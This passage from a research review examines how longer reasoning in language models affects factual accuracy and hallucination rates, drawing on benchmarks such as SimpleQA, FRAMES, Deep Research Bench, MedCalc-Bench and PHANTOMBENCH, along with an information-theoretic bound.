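One possible explanation is that the models guessed more often at high effort. At that setting, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly and had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 16, so it got about 40% wrong and declined almost none. If it was more cautious at low effort, some of the 9-point gain came from lucky guesses. The low setting may also give some models too few tokens to finish, as with the smallest Gemini 2.5 budgets.

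The models may also have recalled more facts. gpt-oss-120b gained over four times as many points as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, perhaps because it has more stored facts to retrieve with longer thinking. We can't tell from accuracy alone how much each explanation contributes.

The most recent results cover only the highest effort levels. In Jackson and colleagues' rankings, GPT-5.5 scored 56% at high and 57% at xhigh in spring 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66% at xhigh and 67% at max in September. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark without the questions that had become too easy, gives Claude Fable 5.2 77% at high, 78% at xhigh and 79% at max. Scores on the revised version can't be compared with earlier ones, but effort levels can still be compared within it.

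Each step up adds about 1 point. A single gain of that size could be rounding or chance, but every step goes in the same direction. Extra guessing is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's gain, because its net score also rose, from 64 at high to 67 at max. Long thinking does seem to help the newest models recall a few more facts.

Other abilities also level off at the highest settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines tests of knowledge work, programming and science in a general index. Fable 5.1 scored 65 on it at xhigh and 66 at max, the same 1-point gain as in its factual accuracy. Gains in general ability and recall differ more at lower settings. GPT-6 Astra's score on the same index rose from 43 at low effort to 55 at high, while GPT-5's factual accuracy rose by only 3 points between the same levels. This comparison is rough because the models and scales are different. Recall can sometimes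 improve substantially too, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 9 points.

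## Why computation cannot supply a missing fact, and when it can help

Thinking doesn't change a model's weights, so if they contain nothing about an answer, thinking longer can't supply it. Zhao and colleagues formalize this as a theorem and offer it as an explanation for the flat accuracy they measured. The theorem holds, but it only limits how high accuracy can go and doesn't predict how soon accuracy stops rising.

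### Facts that no pattern reveals

The argument starts from an idealized question, which Zhao and colleagues call an arbitrary fact, a term from Kalai and colleagues (2025). The question has a fixed list of equally likely possible answers, and the answers to other questions give no hint about which one is right. A stranger's birthday is a close example, because knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help you guess it.

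They then define thinking broadly. A procedure may send any number of queries to a fixed model, base each query on earlier responses, and read the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. It then computes a final answer from the question and the transcript. The definition covers a long chain of thought, a majority vote over a thousand samples, and a request that the model check its own work. It excludes search, further training and any other outside source of information.

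Once a model's weights are fixed, its transcript no longer depends on the truth. If a woman had different birthdays in two possible worlds, but no training text in either world mentioned her birthday, training would produce the same weights in both. When asked for her birthday, the model would be as likely to produce any given transcript in one world as in the other, so the transcript cannot reveal which world it came from.

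### From bits to an error rate

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An answer with 1,024 equally likely possibilities carries 10 bits of uncertainty, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A hint that always rules out half of the possibilities leaves 9 bits, so it shares 1 bit of information with the answer. A hint that always narrows the possibilities to four leaves 2 bits, so it shares 8.

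The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that processing a source can't increase the information it carries about something else. Applied to a model, it gives

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M),

where A is the true answer, M the trained model, T the transcript and R the final response, all for a given question. The response can't carry more information about the answer than the model does.

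Fano's inequality turns this limit into an error rate. After seeing the response, an observer can still be uncertain about two things. One is whether the response is right, which is worth at most 1 bit. The other is which answer is correct if the response is wrong, which is worth at most log₂ m bits for m possible answers. Adding these up and rearranging gives

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m,

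where I is the number of bits the model holds about the answer. An abstention counts as an error here. With 1,024 possible answers, the denominator is 10:

- With 1 bit in the model, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/10, or 80%.
- With 8 bits, it is at least 1 − 9/10, or 10%.

A model could average 1 bit per fact by storing one fact in ten completely and nothing about the others, rather than a fraction of every fact.

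The bound is loose, because with no information it gives an error rate of at least 90%, while a blind guess among 1,024 answers is wrong 99.9% of the time. Replacing the 1-bit maximum with the exact uncertainty about whether the response is right raises the two figures given earlier to about 84% and 14%. The actual error rate can still be much higher than either version of the bound. A model that narrows every question to four equally likely candidates has 8 bits of information about the answer but is wrong 75% of the time.

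The same ceiling implies a minimum number of wrong answers for a model that rarely abstains. With 1 bit per fact, the model can answer at most 20% of the questions correctly. If it attempts 90% of them, it must answer at least 70% of all the questions incorrectly, and if it attempts 30%, the minimum is 10%. The theorem doesn't predict how often a model will answer, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

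### A ceiling does not imply a flat curve

For a fact the model has stored completely, I is 10 bits and the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no limit on accuracy. Accuracy on stored facts could therefore keep rising through 100,000 tokens of thinking without contradicting the theorem.

Explaining a flat accuracy curve also requires assuming that brief thinking recovers most of what a model can recover at all. Zhao and colleagues say only that a modest amount of reasoning may be enough. Measured accuracy supports the assumption because it rises quickly and then levels off in most models, though Gemini 3 Pro is an exception, gaining 9 points between low and high effort.

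The theorem is also hard to apply to a real model, because nobody can directly measure how many bits of information the model holds about an answer. Zhao and colleagues infer this from results. Thinking helped GPT-5 on SimpleQA but not the Qwen3 models, which suggests to them that GPT-5 had the information and the Qwen3 models had too little. This is plausible but somewhat circular, because they infer the amount of information from the same scores it is meant to explain.

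The encoding test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* is a more independent check because it looks for stored facts without relying on the effect of thinking. Thinking recovered far more of the facts that passed this test than of those that failed it, as the theory predicts. But by the same test, most of Gemini 3 Pro's remaining errors concerned facts it had stored. A lack of information can't explain those errors, so something else must stop the model from recalling the facts.

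Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes, and some have one very likely answer. Suppose 90% of French novelists wrote in French, and the other 10% were spread evenly over 1,023 other languages. The uncertainty about any one novelist's language would be about 1.5 bits, compared with 10 bits if all 1,024 languages were equally likely. A model that knew nothing else about the novelist could be right 90% of the time by answering "French". Zhao and colleagues give a version of the bound for such cases and note that a lack of information isn't a serious limit there.

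Other facts can be partly inferred from facts the model has stored. A politician's birth year may be missing from the training data, but the model may have stored that she finished university in 1970. If that leaves four plausible birth years out of 64, the model already has 4 of the 6 bits needed to identify the year. The inequality still applies, because its "information in the model" includes every clue in the weights. So the ceiling can be well above zero even for a fact that never appeared in training, and the model may have to reason to use the clues.

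### Whether computation can create information

By the measures of classical information theory, processing that follows fixed rules adds essentially no information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses something important, since mathematicians clearly gain something when they derive new theorems from axioms without outside data, and the program AlphaZero reached superhuman play at board games from the rules alone. The paper traces the problem to the theory's assumption that observers have unlimited computing power.

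Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had earlier made the point with intercepted messages. An encrypted message contains the same Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because an observer with unlimited computing power could break the code. For anyone else, the encrypted version is useless. They therefore define usable information as

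I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V is the set of prediction methods an observer can use. H_V(Y) measures how badly the best of these methods predicts Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) measures how badly the best one does after seeing it. Decrypting the message raises its usable information from almost zero, so computation creates information by this measure.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but says it isn't a violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Both rely on the same mathematics, in which Shannon's inequality still holds for Shannon's measure, but processing can increase usable information, which is a different quantity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that the inequality is a poor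 guide to choosing a method, since two learners can satisfy the same bound and still differ greatly in the structure they find.

This criticism matters for facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly. Like the encrypted message, such a fact is present but hard to use, and thinking may make it usable. Shannon's measure counts the fact as available from the start, so the theorem can greatly overestimate what a model will recall in practice.

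The criticism doesn't change the conclusion about missing facts. Xu and colleagues prove that if X is independent of Y, X contains no usable information about Y, whichever prediction methods the observer has. Suppose the weights are independent of a woman's birthday because no training text gave any clue to it. Everything the model computes from them is then independent of her birthday too. Although the two theories treat decryption differently, both imply that thinking can't supply an arbitrary fact that training left out.

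They also help explain why mathematics is different. A mathematical question fully determines its answer, so the theorem sets no limit and the only obstacle is the calculation.

### Information-limited and compute-limited questions

Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited when the model has enough information to answer it but hasn't yet extracted or combined that information. They call a question information-limited when the model has too little information to answer it. The label depends on the model and its tools as well as on the question. For example, if a person's birthday isn't in the model's weights, a question about it is information-limited unless the model can search for the date.

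In one test of the distinction, GPT-5 mini was given 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that combines obscure clues. In one question, the model must name an animated film from the 1980s, given that a 2023 article discusses the film's allegory and that a person with the same name as the article's author once won the AIA Henry Adams Medal. The model either answered from memory or used a tool to search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents.

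| GPT-5 mini | Correct, less → more thinking | Wrong, less → more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| With search | 41.2% → 53.0% | 16.6% → 8.0% |
| Without search | no change, with nearly 20 times the tokens | up by more than 10 points |

With search, the abstention rate fell only slightly, from 42% to 39%, so the model didn't improve just by attempting more questions. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 71% to 87%.

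The test supports the distinction but doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because models also tend to search more at higher effort. On the same benchmark, gpt-oss-20b made about 2 searches per question at low effort and 24 at high effort, while its accuracy rose from 13% to 35%. Each search can bring in new information, so the improvement may come from reading more documents as well as from reasoning better about them. A cleaner test would supply all the relevant documents and vary only the amount of reasoning.

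The benchmark's questions are about things that are hard to find, so GPT-5 mini probably never stored many of the answers. Its flat accuracy without search shows that thinking doesn't help much when facts are missing, but not that it fails for facts a model is likely to know.

### More effort in web research

With search, extra thinking can help, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of web-research tasks, such as finding a dataset, checking a claim or extracting a number. Agents carry out the tasks on stored copies of web pages, so changes to the live web don't affect the results. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents and has since expanded the benchmark from 89 tasks to 169.

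In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reported that three of the four best-performing models did no better at high effort than at low. A follow-up, FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance*, found a clear gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the first post had for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard that FutureSearch (2026) updated in June no longer supports that title:

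| Model | Low | Medium | High | Change, low to high | Cost per task, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 54.0 | +5.3 | $0.23 → $0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4 | – | 54.9 | +4.5 | $0.27 → $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 55.3 | +3.9 | $0.24 → $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5 | – | 47.8 | +3.3 | $0.09 → $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7 | – | 54.8 | +1.1 | $0.43 → $0.46 |
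| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3 | 47.4 | 50.2 | +0.9 | $0.24 → $0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 48.1 | −1.5 | $0.25 → $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8 | – | 47.9 | −1.9 | $0.10 → $0.14 |

The average change over these eight models is a gain of 2 points. The leaderboard gives no margins of error, and with 169 tasks a score near 50 has a standard error of up to 3.8 points. Comparing two effort levels on the same tasks is more precise, but the losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash could still be due to chance. The low-effort score for Opus 4.6 fell by 1.7 points between the first post and the June leaderboard, a drop about as large as those losses. The results are better evidence that higher effort often adds little in web research than that it does harm.

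FutureSearch suggests that models at high effort second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources when the real difficulty is finding the information, but its posts don't measure how often this happens. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) gives some indirect support by varying the amount of searching instead of the effort. Its questions ask for complete lists, such as every university that appears in three rankings, and an answer that misses one item scores zero. With high effort and the same search provider throughout, GPT-5.6 Sol got 42.7% right with one search turn, 59.4% with up to five and 73.6% with up to 25.

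A model that searches more also processes more text, so OpenRouter's test doesn't fully separate the effects of information and computation either. Still, the 31-point gain from more searching is much larger than any gain from more effort in FutureSearch's table. The two benchmarks are too different to compare exactly, but together they suggest that effort helps in web research mainly when the model uses it to find or evaluate evidence.

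### Questions that chain several facts

Many questions require more than one stored fact but no search, and a modest improvement in recall can have a large effect on accuracy for these questions. Suppose a model recalls each fact in a chain 80% of the time, independently of the others. It recalls all the facts in a three-fact chain 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. If thinking raises recall to 90% per fact, the model recalls all three 73% of the time, so a gain of 10 percentage points per fact produces a gain of 22 points on the chain.

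This may be part of the reason thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 50 points on FRAMES, where questions combine facts, but by only 21 on SimpleQA. Another part is that GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the FRAMES questions when it didn't think.

Thinking also lets the model write down an intermediate result. If it is asked for the Pink Floyd album from the year Picasso died, it can write the year first and then recall the album. Without thinking, it has to find both in a single pass through its layers. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses Fano's inequality to show that some errors are unavoidable if a single pass extracts fewer bits about the answer than the question requires. More passes can ease that limit, but not the one in Zhao and colleagues' theorem, which holds for any number of passes.

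A single wrong fact can still lead a chain of correct reasoning to the wrong answer. One FRAMES question asks for the central antagonist of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years earlier. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the earlier game is *Borderlands 2* and the antagonist is Handsome Jack. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, correctly subtracted ten years, and chose a different game. Its reasoning briefly included 2022 as a possibility, but it couldn't look up which year was right.

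### Recall, lookup and arithmetic in medicine

Professional work often mixes facts from memory, facts from documents and inference. Doctors, for example, use the Cockcroft–Gault formula to estimate how well the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

Suppose a patient's notes describe a 60-year-old woman who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 88.4 micromoles per liter. The Cockcroft-Gault formula for creatinine clearance uses milligrams per deciliter, so the model divides by 88.4 to get 1.0. The formula then gives (140 − 60) × 72 / (72 × 1.0) × 0.85, or 68 milliliters per minute. The notes contain the patient's age, weight and creatinine level, but unless someone supplies the formula, the model has to recall the constants 140, 72 and 0.85, as well as the conversion factor. It can't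 deduce the formula's constants from the notes, and careful arithmetic won't correct a constant it has misremembered.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, measured how much the missing formula matters on a benchmark of 1,100 patient notes and 55 medical calculators. Adding the relevant formula or scoring rules to the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. On a sample of 275 notes, it raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 36.0% to 85.5%. When the prompt also told the models to work through the problem in steps, GLM-4.6V gained only another 0.5 points, and GLM-4.7 scored 1.5 points lower than without those instructions.

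The gain of about 30 points for GLM-4.6V doesn't show that the model had never stored the formulas. It may have stored some but been unable to recall them, and putting a formula in the prompt helps in either case. Some of the gain also comes from showing the model which version of a calculator the benchmark expected, since several calculators have more than one valid version and the added text came from the benchmark's own code.

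Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to GPT-5.2, at its highest effort and with search and other tools. GPT-5.2 got 140 right. Of the other 58, Krohn-Grimberghe blamed 29 on the model and 19 on faults in the benchmark, and couldn't decide about 10. Once the model had the formula, better reading and calculation could fix most of the remaining errors. Because the model, effort and tools changed together, the result doesn't show how much the extra thinking contributed.

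Small models can do well when they don't have to recall the formula or do the arithmetic. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves the formula and runs the calculation as code. On questions that use an equation, it raised the accuracy of the small model Phi-4-mini from 2% to 68%, slightly above the 64% that the much larger GPT-4o reached with the same help. On calculators that assign points for symptoms, GPT-4o scored 51% and Phi-4-mini 35%. For these, the model still has to interpret the notes, for example to decide whether "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) counts as ascites, because the formula and code can't do that.

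Medical exam questions also combine knowledge with reasoning, and longer thinking helps up to a later point on these than on single facts. In *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), models with 7 and 32 billion parameters improved up to a budget of about 4,000 thinking tokens, beyond which accuracy could fall. Adding "Wait" to force the models to keep thinking brought little benefit and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. After a review of the failures, *m1* concludes that missing medical knowledge had become the main obstacle. Larger models and better training data raised accuracy further.

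*Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives more support to long thinking, reporting that accuracy on medical questions grows with the logarithm of the thinking budget. Each doubling adds about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. The study used multiple-choice questions, which let a model recognize an answer it couldn't have produced, and it cut off thinking at the budget. The smallest budgets may therefore have interrupted useful reasoning, which would make the curve look steeper. *MedFact* (2025), which tests whether models can find errors in Chinese medical texts, reports no gain from forcing them to think longer. The models instead flagged more errors that weren't there.

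Memory affects how well a model reasons even when the text in front of it contains every necessary fact. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with questions that the text answers. It then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones and kept the structure of the text and questions the same. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did worse with the invented versions. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require inference but no arithmetic or dates.

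When the models made these mistakes, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so they weren't simply reciting what they had memorized. Familiar material seems to make the reasoning easier. Supplying a missing fact can therefore make a question answerable without giving the model all the benefits of having learned the subject in training.

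## Why longer thinking can produce more confident wrong answers

However long a model thinks, it can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. How many questions it gets wrong therefore depends on how often it answers as well as on what it can recall. Zhao and colleagues split the hallucination ratio, the wrong share of all questions, accordingly:

hallucination ratio = answer rate × error rate among answers.

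In the earlier 100-question example, a model got 30 questions right and 20 wrong, and declined 50. It answered 50% of the questions and 40% of its answers were wrong, which gives a hallucination ratio of 20%. Suppose that after longer thinking it gets 31 right and 40 wrong, and declines 29. It now answers 71% of the questions and 56% of its answers are wrong, so the ratio is 40%. Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, while the number of wrong answers has doubled.

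The error rate can rise this way without the model getting worse at any question. If its first 50 answers stay the same, one of the 21 new answers is right and 20 are wrong. The model had declined these questions before, so they are probably among the hardest for it, and answering them raises its error rate.

### More answers, most of them wrong

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in several OpenAI models. Going from low to high effort on SimpleQA made the models think more than eight times as long, and their wrong answers rose by these amounts:

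- GPT-5: 9 points
- o3-mini: 12 points
- GPT-5 mini: over 15 points
- gpt-oss-20b: 25 points

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers with a little thinking than with none, but their error rates rose again with a lot of thinking. GPT-5 was wrong on 24.5% of the questions without thinking, 14.9% at low effort and about 24% at high effort. For GPT-5 mini, the error rate fell from 82.4% to 40.6%, then rose to over 55%. GPT-5 answered nearly the same share of questions correctly at low and high effort, but gave about 9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions at low effort.

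To find out where the new wrong answers came from, the researchers looked at questions that a model got wrong after longer thinking but not after shorter thinking. With shorter thinking, the model had either answered these questions correctly or abstained. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b had abstained in 95.0% of these cases. The share was over 85% on FACTS Parametric and FRAMES.

Most of these models had instructions to answer only when sure, but they still attempted more questions when they thought longer. GPT-5 mini showed the same rise without that instruction, so the effect doesn't depend on it.

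Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave more wrong answers with longer thinking. Its rate of wrong answers rose by more than 5 points on all three benchmarks, partly because it had often declined to answer when its smallest budgets cut off its thinking.

### How a guess hardens

One SimpleQA question asks what year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. The correct answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer.

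At high effort, the model considered 2008 and 2004 before writing that AAAI had recognized him "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that it recalled reading about the 2005 award, that his CV might list the award, and that the 2005 list on AAAI's website included his name. It finally wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and answered 2005.

The model had no access to a CV or a website, so these supporting details came from the same weights as the guess. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. A language model could show something similar simply because it predicts each token from the text so far. Once "2005" is in the text, sentences that agree with it become more likely, and each of those sentences makes "2005" more likely as the answer.

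A model can also invent a search to support its answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had enough tokens to finish thinking about Jeffrey Epstein's bond, the summary of its thinking described CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all giving the amount as $2 million. The model had no search tool, and the correct amount was $3,000.

Zhao and colleagues also measured where gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers first appeared in its thinking. On SimpleQA, they appeared on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the average fell from 68.2% to 26.3%. The wrong answers recurred more often at high effort.

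These positions are relative to the length of the thinking, so "earlier" is somewhat misleading. If the model thinks for 100 tokens at low effort and 800 at high effort, the wrong answer first appears after about 46 tokens at low effort and 138 at high effort. At high effort, the model therefore writes more before it first names the answer it will give, but most of the additional thinking comes afterward, where the text grows from 54 tokens to 662.

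This measurement doesn't show that the later text causes the error. It covers only wrong answers, and right answers may also appear early and recur often. The two sets of questions also differ, because the high-effort set includes many that the model declined to answer at low effort.

The wording of a model's thinking is also weak evidence of its confidence. The model generates "I'm fairly sure" as it does any other text, and longer thinking has more chances to include such a phrase even if the probability of each answer stays the same. In the filler experiments, a model's answer could change even when its thinking had no content, so the written reasons need not be what produced the answer. Zhao and colleagues state in their analysis that longer reasoning induces confirmation bias, but the traces support only the weaker claim in their abstract, that the patterns are consistent with it.

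The traces do show a difference in behavior: under the same instruction to answer only when sure, the model declined after short thinking and answered after long thinking. A more direct test of confidence would interrupt the thinking at several points, sample many answers at each, and check whether agreement among the answers grows faster than their accuracy.

### False facts in the thinking

While reasoning about Mylopoulos, gpt-oss-20b also wrote, falsely, that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would rule out 1993. A false statement can therefore mislead a model even when it isn't a proposed answer, just as a true related fact can help the model recall the right answer.

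Gekhman and colleagues measured how often thinking with false facts leads to wrong answers. For each question, they took 100 samples of Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking, extracted the facts, and had the same model check each fact with web search. They left out samples that contained no facts and samples with facts that the search couldn't settle. In a small human review, nearly all of the remaining verdicts were right. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

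| | All facts true | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Differences between questions could explain much of this gap. A model that has stored little about an obscure author will tend to make mistakes in both its thinking and its answer. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question, using only questions with at least ten samples of each kind. They left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong.

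They then fitted a line to predict accuracy on each question with false facts from accuracy with only true ones. If false facts made no difference, the line would pass through the origin with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the fitted lines also pass through the origin, a model that answers a question correctly 50% of the time with only true facts would do so about 42% of the time with a false one. The difference on EntityQuestions could then be at most 14 points, so most of the 39-point gap in the table would reflect differences in question difficulty.

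Even these slopes may exaggerate the harm. Accuracy measured on as few as ten samples is imprecise, so a question with a true accuracy of 50% can easily come out at 30% or 70%. Such random error in the predictor flattens a fitted line, so the slope would probably fall below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The comparison is also observational, and in some samples the model may have followed a bad line of reasoning that led to both the false fact and the wrong answer.

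Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting the false statements themselves. *PHRBENCH* (2026) used 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, and added either true or false background information to each prompt. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 points lower with the false information. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell only 1.7 points. Models rarely both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer.

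This shows that false statements in the prompt can cause wrong answers, but most of the questions required reasoning, and a model may treat a user's claim differently from one it generated itself.

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how accurate a model would be if it used only thinking in which every recalled fact is true. Accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Most of the gain on SimpleQA Verified comes from choosing thinking that recalls any facts at all. Requiring those facts to be true adds 1.1 percentage points there and 1.4 on EntityQuestions.

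These gains are hard to achieve because the selection relies on web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer instead. The researchers suggest using such checks in training to reward thinking that contains true facts, so that the model could then answer without search.

### Right answers that thinking overturns

Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares five Qwen3 models' answers to TriviaQA questions with thinking off and on. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is calculated from them and the published totals.

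| Model size | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Net gain | Share of right direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.32% | 5.38% | +6.94 | 22% |
| 4 billion | 12.15% | 5.83% | +6.32 | 15% |
| 8 billion | 11.74% | 7.50% | +4.24 | 14% |
| 14 billion | 10.45% | 6.75% | +3.70 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 10.22% | 6.27% | +3.95 | 10% |

Thinking helped every model overall, but it also turned many correct answers into wrong ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it corrected nearly 12% of the answers and spoiled 7.5%, for a net gain of 4 points. Larger models lost a smaller share of the answers they could get right without thinking.

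When asked which country administers Christmas Island, one model correctly answered Australia without thinking. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues report that such thinking often contains phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". These models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, whereas gpt-oss-20b in the Mylopoulos example stuck to a wrong guess.

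Some of these reversals are probably chance. The models pick tokens partly at random, so a model that answered the same questions twice without thinking would also get some right the first time and wrong the second. Comparing two runs in the same mode would show how many reversals to expect by chance. The table compares thinking with no thinking, so it doesn't show that longer thinking overturns more answers than short thinking. On SimpleQA, only about 5% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers at high effort replaced right ones.

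Wang and colleagues trained models to avoid such reversals. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning compares only responses with thinking, so a model learns nothing from a question when all those responses are wrong, even if it could have answered correctly without thinking.

MARGO uses six responses with thinking and two without. A right answer scores 1 and any other response scores −1. If both responses without thinking are right and all six with thinking are wrong, the average score is −0.5. The right responses are then 1.5 above average and the wrong ones 0.5 below, so training makes that thinking less likely.

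On six sets of factual questions, MARGO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B with thinking from 27.6% to 29.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions raised it to 27.9%. For Qwen3-4B, MARGO raised accuracy from 22.8% to 25.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 23.3%. MARGO also reduced the number of questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it.

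The gains depended on training with questions where thinking made a clear difference, and they almost disappeared with randomly chosen questions. Qwen3-32B graded answers both during training and in the final test, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that grader accepts.

### When more computation reduces wrong answers

Two of the 14 models that Zhao and colleagues tested made fewer errors when they thought longer. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's share fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA as its thinking grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, and by about 8 points on each of the other two benchmarks.

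With longer thinking, Grok-3 mini and the DeepSeek model reduced their wrong answers mainly by declining more questions rather than by recalling more. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini no longer got wrong, it declined 93.1% and answered 6.9% correctly. For the DeepSeek model, the share declined was 88.8%. So longer thinking can make a model more or less cautious, depending on the model. After this improvement, the DeepSeek model still gave more wrong answers than some other small open models, such as Qwen3-8B.

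Gemini 2.5 Pro improved differently on FRAMES. When its thinking budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the answers that stopped being wrong became correct. One question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the summary of the model's thinking ended at her new birth year, 1958, and it answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it had enough tokens to work out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and it correctly answered Harold Wilson.

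Majority voting reduced wrong answers more consistently than longer thinking did. Taking 15 samples instead of one reduced wrong answers by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and over 15 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. High effort, by contrast, increased them by over 15 points for GPT-5 mini and 12 for o3-mini. If the main goal is fewer false statements from these models, several short attempts are a better use of computation than one long one.

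Voting helps partly because "I don't know" is a single option, while wrong answers can be split among many names. Suppose six of 15 samples answer "I don't know", four give the same wrong name, and the other five each give a different name. A single sample declines only 40% of the time, but "I don't know" wins the vote because no name gets more than four votes.

The results fit this explanation. For GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, 74–87% of the wrong answers that voting removed became abstentions, as did over 92% for the two small open models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, with two thirds of its removed errors on FACTS Parametric becoming right answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have broader knowledge, or that a Google model may do better on questions that resemble search queries.

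### Questions about things that don't exist

On ordinary factual questions, a model that answers more often may be recalling more or guessing more. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking models about things that don't exist. They combined parts of real names into about 62,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any answer that treats the invented thing as real counts as a hallucination.

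The reasoning models Jung and Gonen tested often invented details about terms that don't exist. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b invented a meaning for 55% of the terms in one subset and a place of origin for 73%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B invented a meaning for 67%. Yet when asked directly whether a term existed, gpt-oss-20b wrongly treated it as real only 4% of the time. A question that presupposes a term exists is much more likely to produce a false answer than one that asks whether it does.

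Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. Most of the non-reasoning models did better, and Qwen 2.5 7B invented a meaning for only 11% of the terms. But Gemma 3 12B, which also has no built-in thinking, did worst, at 87%. The models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

gpt-oss-20b's error rate was lower at medium reasoning effort than at low effort for every type of question. For the terms, it fell from 55% to 41% on meanings, from 55% to 31% on dates and from 73% to 44% on places.

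However, these figures count only finished answers. At medium effort, the model often hit the token limit while still thinking, and it finished only 25% of the questions about where a term came from. It gave false answers to 11% of all these questions. If every unfinished response had also ended in a false answer, the rate would have been 86%, higher than the 73% at low effort.

The drop is secure only for questions about the meanings of terms, where 80% of the responses finished. Even if all the unfinished responses had been false, the rate of false responses would have been 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort. For the other seven combinations of question type and subset, the missing answers could reverse the result. At high effort, so few responses finished that Jung and Gonen don't report a rate.

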